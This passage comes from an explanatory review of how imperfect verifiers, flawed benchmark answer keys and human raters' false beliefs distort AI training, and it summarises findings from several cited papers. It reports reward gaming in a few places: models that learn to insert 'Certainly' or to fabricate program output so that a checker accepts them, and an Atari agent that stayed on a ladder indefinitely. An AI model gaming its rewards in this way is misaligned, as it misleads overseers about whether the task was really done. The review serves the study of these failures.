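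Refusals are still worth testing in benchmarks. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar reliability over five runs.

### Whether the corrected tasks accept the upgrade

Kirgis and colleagues list 25 faults. One is a broken cabin upgrade tool, but none is about upgrading a basic economy ticket to change its flights. However, they instructed the AI models that helped with the search to fault the benchmark when an agent complies with the written policy but fails because the answer key is stricter. Opus 4.5's failure would probably count as the benchmark's error by that standard, which follows the letter of the policy.

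By the time Sierra released τ²-bench, it had audited the simulated customers and fixed problems such as conversations that ended too early. In March 2026 it released another version with corrections to the tasks themselves. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits Amazon's audit for many of these corrections and Anthropic for several others. The project's code page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes, including removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Both sources describe the fixes by type rather than by task, so it is unclear whether the upgrade still fails.

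The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic's corrected version deals with the loopholes. Anthropic could have rewritten the policy to forbid the upgrade route, making refusal the right answer, or accepted the upgraded booking, making Opus 4.5's original answer right. Either change could raise the model's score, so the increase to 87.8% doesn't show which one Anthropic made.

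## Automatic checkers that reject right answers during training

Wrongly rejecting a correct answer during training changes the model, while the same error on a benchmark only lowers a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times and is right four times. With a correct verifier the average reward is 0.5. If the verifier rejects one of the right answers, the average falls to 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the average from each reward gives:

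| | Correct verifier | Verifier that rejects one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three right answers | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| The fourth right answer | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| Four wrong answers | −0.5 | −0.375 |

The rejected answer gets the same penalty as the wrong ones. The mistake also changes the other seven values, because each depends on the group's average. Training therefore reinforces the three accepted answers too strongly and penalizes the wrong answers too weakly. Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the standard deviation, which changes +0.625 and −0.375 to +1.29 and −0.77 but keeps their order.

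If only one of the eight answers to a hard question is right and the checker rejects it, the model learns nothing from that question.

### How often verifiers reject right answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false rejections on a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They had a model answer each problem four times and took the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then judged these answers, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if both accepted it. By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models about only one.

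The most common reason checkers rejected right answers was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejections. The false rejection rate, the share of right answers that a verifier rejects, is lower. The model gave about a million answers in total, so if the verifier correctly accepted nearly all of the others, it rejected about 10% of the right answers.

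In their survey, Gupta and Joshi collected rates for other verifiers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model for mathematics.

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Language models that act as verifiers usually accept too many wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. The survey takes its figures from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The 2.0% figure may be too low for real training because the test's wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

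Rejection rates also depend on the questions. Rule-based verifiers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics on average, but 42% to 65% in general science. One language model, judging without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Right answers to hard problems are already rare, so each one wrongly rejected matters more to a training group.

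### Why random errors mostly slow learning down

An error is random if the verifier rejects every right answer with the same probability, FNR, and accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, FPR. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the average reward for an answer whose true reward is $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, r.$$

A right answer ($r = 1$) earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one ($r = 0$) earns FPR. Right answers therefore still rank above wrong ones as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. The FPR at the start of the formula is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. What remains is the correct update multiplied by

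$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

If a verifier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.6. In the example with four right answers out of eight, a right answer then gets +0.3 on average instead of +0.5. A right answer will sometimes get a penalty, but the verifier will probably accept it the next time the model gives it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for $p$, the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong:

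$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out eventually, and random errors affect only how long that takes. If $J$ is 0, the model learns nothing. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and added random errors to the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

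| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of its right answers. But all the runs were the same length, so we don't know whether the slower ones would have caught up.

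In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) got a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on basic Python problems. In their main experiment, the verifier sometimes reversed every result in a group, turning passes into failures and vice versa. If it does this to 20% of groups, the reversed updates cancel out an equal number of correct ones, so the average update is 60% as large as it would be without errors.

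Trained without checker errors, the model scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems, where the score is roughly the share of tests passed. The average drop in score stayed below 0.01 at every error rate up to 20% and was about 0.02 at 30%. At 40% and above, scores fell sharply. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a drop of 0.029, so the data don't fully support the paper's title. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm, since it changes how the answers in a group rank against each other. Doing this to 10% of answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result comes from only two runs.

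Many developers add a penalty during training that keeps the model close to its original version. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, random errors also lower the model's final accuracy. The errors weaken the effect of the rewards but not the effect of the penalty.

Some models also tolerate errors much better than others. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the equation predicts only slower learning.

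### Verifiers that always reject one kind of right answer

The experiments with random errors leave out the case where a verifier rejects the same kind of answer every time. Suppose the right answer is one half, and the model writes "1/2" 30% of the time, "0.5" 30% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. One verifier rejects half of all right answers at random. Another rejects every "0.5" and nothing else that is right. Both have a false rejection rate of 50%, and the average reward is 0.3 in both cases, but the average updates differ:

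| Answer | Half rejected at random | Every "0.5" rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "1/2" | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| "0.5" | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both right answers become more common when the errors are random, but the systematic error penalizes "0.5" as a wrong answer every time, so the model learns to stop giving it. The verifier's false rejection rate then falls toward zero because the model no longer gives the right answers it would reject, even though the verifier hasn't improved.

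Even a correct verifier can reduce the variety of right answers. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common form of right answer gradually replaces the others. If 60% of right answers are "0.5" and 40% are "1/2", a form's share grows only if it exceeds $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so "0.5" would replace "1/2". If the verifier wrongly rejected "0.5", "1/2" would replace it instead.

Losing a number format hardly matters, because the model can write the same answer another way. Egashira and colleagues tested such errors in the experiments on decimal sums described earlier. One verifier rejected right answers that contained the code that starts a displayed formula, which the models often used, and another rejected those that lacked it. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo. The table gives both models' accuracy after training.

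| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random rejections lowered OLMo's accuracy by 13.5 points, while rejecting answers with the formula code lowered it by only half a point. The model could stop using the code, but it could not avoid random rejections. So a systematic error is worse for the answers it affects, but may lower overall accuracy less if the model has another way to answer correctly.

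When a checker rejects right answers, a model can learn strange ways to get its answers accepted, such as the Chinese answers and the English filler that Qwen and OLMo learned when the verifier rejected English. Both models got better at arithmetic, which is all the accuracy figures measure. But someone who asks a question in English would presumably prefer an answer in English, without the filler.

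The way a model avoids a mistaken penalty can also affect how it responds to other errors. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with a reward for the word "Certainly", and the ban took priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English word, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

Verifiers in actual use can have the same fault without anyone noticing. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and collected eight answers to each. They compared a verifier that requires an exact match with a more careful program that allows for different ways of writing a number. The exact-match verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected many right ones:

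| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Qwen3-8B solved 75% of the Japanese problems, but it usually put angle brackets around the number. Those brackets account for 307 of the 308 correct Japanese answers that the verifier rejected. The other two models' formatting habits mostly affected their English answers. Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested the verifier on a prepared list of answer formats, and its error rate was about 71% in all three languages. A developer who saw only that test would know that the verifier was too strict, but not that it would penalize one model's Japanese answers so heavily.

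When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a plain number, the difference in false rejection rates between languages nearly disappeared. The model was still less accurate in Japanese than in English, so the verifier's false rejections caused only part of the original difference in rewards.

They also tested a model before and after training it with a rule-based verifier. The model's true accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the gap between the languages with the most and fewest scoring errors widened from 41.7 to 50.0 points. Training had apparently not eliminated the rejected formats, although the simple theory predicts that it eventually would. This is weak evidence either way because the test included only 68 answers from each version of the model.

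### Which kind of error does more damage

Rad and colleagues warn that false acceptances are especially dangerous. In their experiment, both kinds of error gave the same $J$ of 0.3, but the model solved 16.0% of problems after training with false rejections and 14.6% after training with false acceptances. Egashira and colleagues found a much larger difference with systematic errors. Xu and colleagues, however, conclude that false rejections "severely impair" training.

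The disagreement arises partly because the effect of each type of error depends on how often the model is right. Rad and colleagues' equation divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards, so it predicts faster learning when rewards vary less. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 if the checker rejects 70% of right answers and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The equation therefore predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections. Most of the model's answers to such a question are wrong, so false acceptances change many more rewards than false rejections do.

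Once the model is right more than half of the time, the order reverses. Late in training, according to the same analysis, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false rejections, but only $1/t$ if there are some. The experiment stopped long before that point, with the best run solving only about 21% of the problems.

The equation also assumes that the model gives a very large number of answers to each question. In a group of eight answers, a model that is right 12.8% of the time has a 67% chance of giving at least one right answer. If the verifier rejects 70% of right answers, the chance that it rewards at least one falls to 27%. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight and still found false rejections less harmful, despite this loss.

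Xu and colleagues observed the effect with a real verifier. Early in training, the verifier found no right answer in the model's group of answers for 50% of the questions, when the true figure was 35%. In the 15% of questions that made up the difference, the model had solved the problem at least once and got no credit.

To measure how much rejecting right answers hurt training, the researchers repeated it with a small model that rechecked rejected answers. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 54.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% without rechecking. Nearly all of that difference came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points.

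The true gain on those three may be larger, because the researchers scored them with the same rule-based verifier that had rejected right answers in training. But they had chosen training questions on which the verifier was known to wrongly reject answers, so the gain from training on an ordinary set of questions would probably be smaller.

How much harm false acceptances do depends on whether a model can learn to cause them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a model could earn a reward just by using a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, so accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up the output, and the model's arithmetic got worse.

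Wrong programs that pass weak tests may not offer such a shortcut. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models from three families using programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions. The share of rewards going to those solutions fell in one family and stayed about the same in the other two. They report that the weak tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. They also report that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones were wrong, so the stricter tests apparently rejected correct programs.

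Plesner and colleagues tried to compare rejecting right answers with accepting wrong ones directly, using 25 combinations of error rates. Each error applied to a whole group of answers at once, so an error either made every reward 0, by rejecting all the right answers, or made every reward 1, by accepting all the wrong ones. The model learns nothing about which answers are right when all the rewards are equal, so the design can't show which error is worse. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put avoiding false acceptances first, but Plesner and colleagues state in the revised version that the experiment doesn't support a general preference.

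The same researchers also trained Qwen3 8B with language models as verifiers. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of right answers, so false rejections alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller verifier accepted more wrong answers relative to right ones, and its rewards kept rising while the trained model's real score fell. This fits the view that false acceptances do more harm when a model can exploit them, but the researchers did only one run with each verifier, and the two verifiers judged different sets of answers.

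A verifier that misunderstands the environment can both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose a program scores the delivery robot's routes using a map that shows the closed bridge as open. It rejects every detour and accepts every attempt to cross the bridge. Both error rates are 100%, so $J$ is −1, and more training makes the robot worse. The robot arrives 8 minutes later when it tries the bridge instead of taking the detour, whereas a model that switches from "0.5" to "1/2" is still right.

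## Human raters with a wrong picture of how the environment works

A person who rates a robot can misjudge its behavior because they have a wrong picture of its surroundings, just as a checking program with an outdated map misjudges routes. Developers can't inspect the person's picture directly and correct it, as they could the map. They see only which behavior the person preferred. To infer what the person wants, the training algorithm needs an assumption about how people's beliefs affect their choices.

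This assumption matters most when raters watch short clips instead of complete runs. A clip, or partial trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions that can stop before the task is over. Raters may judge only what the clip shows, or they may also consider what they think would probably happen next, based on their understanding of the environment.

### Three ways to score a clip

In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid, the robot's rater wrongly believes that the left edge wraps around to the right. The rater must choose between clip A, in which the robot takes one step left, and clip B, in which it takes two steps right, toward the treasure.

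Suppose the grid in the example is a single row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the treasure, where it can stay without losing more. Clip A leaves the robot 6 steps from the treasure, and clip B leaves it 3 steps away. The person is right about clip B, but thinks that after clip A the robot needs only one more step, through the left wall.

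Researchers have proposed several formulas for how people score clips. Marklund and Van Roy compare three:

| Account | Score of a clip with $T$ steps |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$ |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\right]$ |
| Bootstrapped return | the partial return plus $V(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the state in which the clip ends |

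Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total reward the person expects from state $s$ onward. $Q(s,a)$ is the total they expect if the robot takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. An advantage is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Under all three accounts, the person chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's.

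| Account and beliefs | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, any beliefs | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, false belief | 0 | −3 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, false belief | −2 | −5 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | −7 | −5 | B |

The bootstrapped return measures the length of the whole trip as the person imagines it. A person with the false belief expects a 2-step trip with clip A and a 5-step trip with clip B. Cumulative advantage compares each trip with the shortest one the person thinks possible, which is 2 steps, so clip B scores −3.

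Partial return favors A even for a person who knows the grid, because A is the shorter clip. That is implausible for someone who wants the robot to reach the treasure. But a person with the false belief prefers A under every account, so this one choice can't show which account is right. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return also give the same size of difference between the clips, 3 points with the false belief and 2 with correct beliefs. They always give the same difference when both clips start in the same place and every action has the effect the person expects.

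### How a false belief becomes a false goal

The accounts differ in what a robot would learn from the person's choices. Suppose the person chooses by cumulative advantage, and the robot knows the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes the person knows this too. With enough comparisons, the robot can learn the advantage the person assigns to every action. The person assigns an advantage of 0 to pushing left against the wall in cell 1, because they think this is the quickest way to the treasure. The robot knows the push leads nowhere, so it can only conclude that the person likes pushing against the wall.

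The advantages themselves are one set of rewards that fits these choices, with 0 for every action the person considers best and a negative number for the others. Under those rewards, walking from cell 2 to the treasure earns a total of -3, while walking to the left wall and pushing against it forever earns 0, so the robot pushes the wall. If it started in cells 4 to 6, it would still go to the treasure, because the person also thinks right is the best direction from there. A developer who tested the robot only near the treasure would find nothing wrong.

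Now suppose the person chooses by bootstrapped return. In one clip, the robot in cell 1 pushes the wall once, and in another it pushes twice. Both clips end in cell 1, so the person expects the same future after each, and the scores of −2 and −3 differ only by the penalty for the extra push. Under cumulative advantage, both clips would score 0.

From many such comparisons, a learning algorithm can estimate the rewards and the person's expectations separately. The false belief then appears as a high expected value for cell 1, while the reward for pushing the wall is still −1. The robot can ignore the person's expectations, plan with the rewards and its own correct map, and walk right.

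The method works because a clip shows both the robot's action and its result. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return judges the robot by its position, which is still cell 1, while someone who chooses by cumulative advantage judges the push by where it should have led.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures, so the person prefers the future with more expected reward in the long run.

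The second axiom requires the person to imagine one way the environment works and one way the robot will behave. They must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that begins with that clip and continues as they imagine. The robot's starting point must stop mattering in the long run of this imagined future, but the future doesn't have to be realistic.

If both axioms hold, there is a reward function $r$ and a value function $V$ whose bootstrapped returns match all the person's preferences between clips. In every such pair, $r$ also correctly describes the person's preferences between complete futures. It matters that this holds for every pair, because several pairs may fit the same choices and a learning algorithm can't tell which one the person has in mind.

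False beliefs affect the rewards only through the average reward in the imagined future, so they can't distort them. In the proof, this average lowers the reward of every step by the same amount, which doesn't change how endless futures rank. The theorem covers only endless futures. In a task that ends, lowering every reward could lead a robot to finish early.

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. One knows that the robot can't pass through walls, and the other believes the grid wraps around. The simulated people compared random clips of three states each. The algorithm recovered the same rewards from both, although the two often chose differently. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 600 for each of the grid's 25 cells.

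That figure comes from a deliberately hard version in which the two clips in a pair never ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same cell, because the person's expectations then cancelled out. It was slower when the researchers multiplied the person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations influenced the choices more than the rewards did.

### When beliefs change during rating

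The simulated people chose exactly as the theory assumes and never learned from the clips. Some of the random clips showed the robot walking into a wall and staying where it was, but the second person kept believing it could pass through, which a real person would probably notice was wrong. The clips that best separate goals from beliefs, such as those of a robot pushing against a wall, are also the most likely to correct the false belief.

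Suppose the person chooses clip A over clip B about 95% of the time before discovering the mistake and 12% afterward, with half of the choices made in each period. They choose A 54% of the time overall, so an algorithm that assumes fixed beliefs estimates that they hardly care which way the robot goes. The estimated rewards may still be right, because when clips have the same ending, the person's expectations cancel out whichever belief they hold. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the environment and learn from the clips.

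The problem is harder if the person's expectations depend on how the robot reached the end of the clip. Suppose the robot walks from cell 2 to cell 4 in two steps in one clip, but turns back once and takes four steps in another. The second clip scores 2 points lower. If the person also expects a robot that turns back to waste another 3 steps later, the difference becomes 5 points. The algorithm treats clips with the same ending as having the same future, so it attributes all 5 points to the rewards and overestimates the penalty for turning back.

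People seem to judge an agent's behavior partly by what they think the agent can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. All participants then compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015).

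The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 46 per group, and only the answers participants were extremely confident about. Still, if one video can change what raters expect from a car, the clips they rate might do the same.

To see how such beliefs affect training, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a grid with cliffs. Some of the robot's moves were random, and the simulated rater had a correct or incorrect belief about how many. The table shows the robot's average return after training on the rater's preferences:

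| Rater's belief | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A rater who underestimates the robot penalizes a sound strategy. A robot that never slips can safely walk along the cliff, but a rater who thinks 30% of its moves are random prefers a detour, which lowers the robot's return from 7.92 to 1.71. Overestimating the robot is also harmful, because a clumsy robot then learns to walk near the cliffs and often falls off. A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four cases. In the fourth, 10% of moves were random, and the robot did better with a rater who believed none were than with one who knew the truth.

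The researchers also prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained robot's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step into the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point could lower the return by up to 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random errors and that training follows all their preferences.

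### When people choose by another account

An algorithm can also use the wrong formula for how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy work out when an algorithm with unlimited data would recover a person's real goals, for each pairing of the formula the person follows and the formula the algorithm uses. For choices based on cumulative advantage, they assume that the algorithm has an accurate model of the environment.

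| How the person chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Assumes cumulative advantage | Assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest choice is to assume bootstrapped return, since this works whenever any of the three assumptions does. Partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which the person expects nothing after the clip. But if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, all three fail.

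That case could be common. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the cumulative advantage account, which they called regret, and found that it matched people's choices better than partial return. *SP3O* (2026), a training method that builds on this finding, uses a formula between the two accounts, on the grounds that people imagine what happens after a clip ends.

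There is less evidence for bootstrapped return than for regret. Marklund and Van Roy tested it on simulated people, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) leaves it to future work. However, some of the evidence for regret may support bootstrapped return equally well, because the two often predict the same choices. Researchers would need clips in which an action does not have the effect the person expects to tell them apart.

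Another option is to show people complete runs, so they don't have to imagine the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated feedback, partly because partial return on short clips does not match human judgments. In the treasure grid, the person would see one robot arrive after 5 steps and another stuck at the wall. But a preference between two long runs gives little information about which steps were good.

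Using the wrong account of how people choose can be harmful even if their beliefs are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a person who chooses between clips by bootstrapped return and an algorithm that assumes the person chooses by partial return. If the clips are single steps from the same state, the algorithm learns the person's values as if they were rewards. It then rewards the robot for being close to a goal as well as for reaching it.

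In the treasure grid this might do no harm, since the treasure has the highest value and the robot can stay there. The researchers' own example is a task in which the robot can't stay at the goal. It starts in a waiting state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then passes through an intermediate state, which costs 1, reaches a goal worth 20, and returns to the waiting state. If attempts succeed 1 time in 15, the rewards work out as follows:

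| State | Real reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

A robot that keeps going to the goal earns an average true reward of 1.1 per step. Its average under the learned rewards is only 2.1, because it spends most of its time waiting. If it stops in the intermediate state, it earns 16.8 per step under the learned rewards but actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit, mixing even a small share of the values into the rewards has the same effect.

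They think this may explain an earlier result from Atari games. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The people who gave the feedback presumably knew that the ladder was only a way to get the key.

### Inferring beliefs from people's actions

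Researchers studied false beliefs in people's own actions before they studied them in comparisons. If a person steering the robot drives it left from cell 2, they may believe that the grid wraps around, want the robot at the left wall, or be bad at steering.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's actions alone can't reveal their goal. Any goal, combined with a suitable planning method, would produce exactly the observed behavior. Even unlimited data would not help without some assumption about how people plan.

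Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this problem by first observing people do tasks with known goals. Their algorithm searches for beliefs about the environment that would make people's actions nearly optimal, then uses those beliefs to interpret what people do when their goal is unknown.

The algorithm needs data from several known tasks. If the person only drives toward the treasure, the algorithm could explain every action by assuming the person believes that action leads straight to the treasure. If the person also drives the robot from cell 6 to cell 1 by going right, a belief that the grid wraps around becomes a much better explanation.

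In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, a person confused the controls, so that pressing "left" might move the robot down. A standard algorithm that assumed the person understood the controls learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards after the researchers gave it the person's inferred beliefs about the controls.

The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. People often crashed, and their actions made more sense for a slower game with weaker forces. They then had a program work out where each player was trying to go and choose an action that would take the lander there in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

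These results don't prove that the players had false beliefs about gravity. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which probably made it easier to control. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The program could help in either case, but an explanation of the physics would help only players who had misunderstood it.

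Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan, including biases no one had described in advance. Knowing the goals of some tasks helped, and learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network they used to imitate human planning was inaccurate enough to cancel out the benefit. They concluded that algorithms would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

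### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No algorithm will have a perfect model of what people believe. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even small errors in such a model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous controls, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm assumes but has very different goals from those it infers.

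This imaginary person differs from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. It requires roughly that raising the reward for something never makes a person less likely to choose it. The expected squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the person's real behavior is from the model's predictions on average, and $c$ depends on how strongly behavior responds to rewards. If the person has false beliefs about the environment and the model assumes correct ones,

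$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest difference between the real and the believed probabilities of an action's outcomes. The formula is useful for slight misunderstandings that apply everywhere, such as underestimating how often a robot slips. In the treasure grid, the person is completely wrong about one action, so $\Delta_P$ is 2, its maximum. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit on $D$ is 800, which is far too high to rule out a false goal.

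In Hong and colleagues' experiments, smaller errors in the model did lead to smaller errors in the rewards. This was also true in Lunar Lander with data from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so an error could move the landing site but not create an unrelated goal such as pushing a wall.

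More recent work studies people's comparisons instead of their actions, and also considers errors in the algorithm's own model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci (June 2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyzed an algorithm that can't fully observe the environment and estimates its state with an imperfect model. Errors in the model cause errors in the estimated states, which carry over into the algorithm's description of each clip and then into the rewards.

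Under certain conditions, the errors in the estimated states stay bounded. Each step adds a new error, but at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the old error carries over to the next step. The total error is therefore at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error added in a single step, or 10 times if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

In Zolnouri and Cayci's limit on the final error in the rewards, one part shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part that comes from the faulty model does not. If the robot in the treasure grid had the wrong map and the person had the right one, more comparisons would not be enough to correct the robot's mistake. The developers would have to improve its map.

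## Human raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can understand an environment perfectly and still misjudge an agent because they don't see everything it did. This happens easily when an AI agent runs commands on a computer and the rater reads only a log of the output. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so a short log can mean that everything worked or that the agent did nothing.

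Lang and colleagues study the problem with two small examples in which an agent installs software. In both, the rater knows what each outcome is worth and is unsure only about what an empty log means.

### A quiet install that looks like no install

In one example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then either stop or try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A quiet install of NumPy prints a message only if it fails. A verbose install also prints a long report if it succeeds, which the rater would rather not read. After a successful quiet install, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing Python.

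We count points from the moment Python is in place. A successful install is worth 5, a failed one −1, and stopping 0. The verbose report subtracts 1 point, so a successful verbose install is worth 4. NumPy installs successfully half the time.

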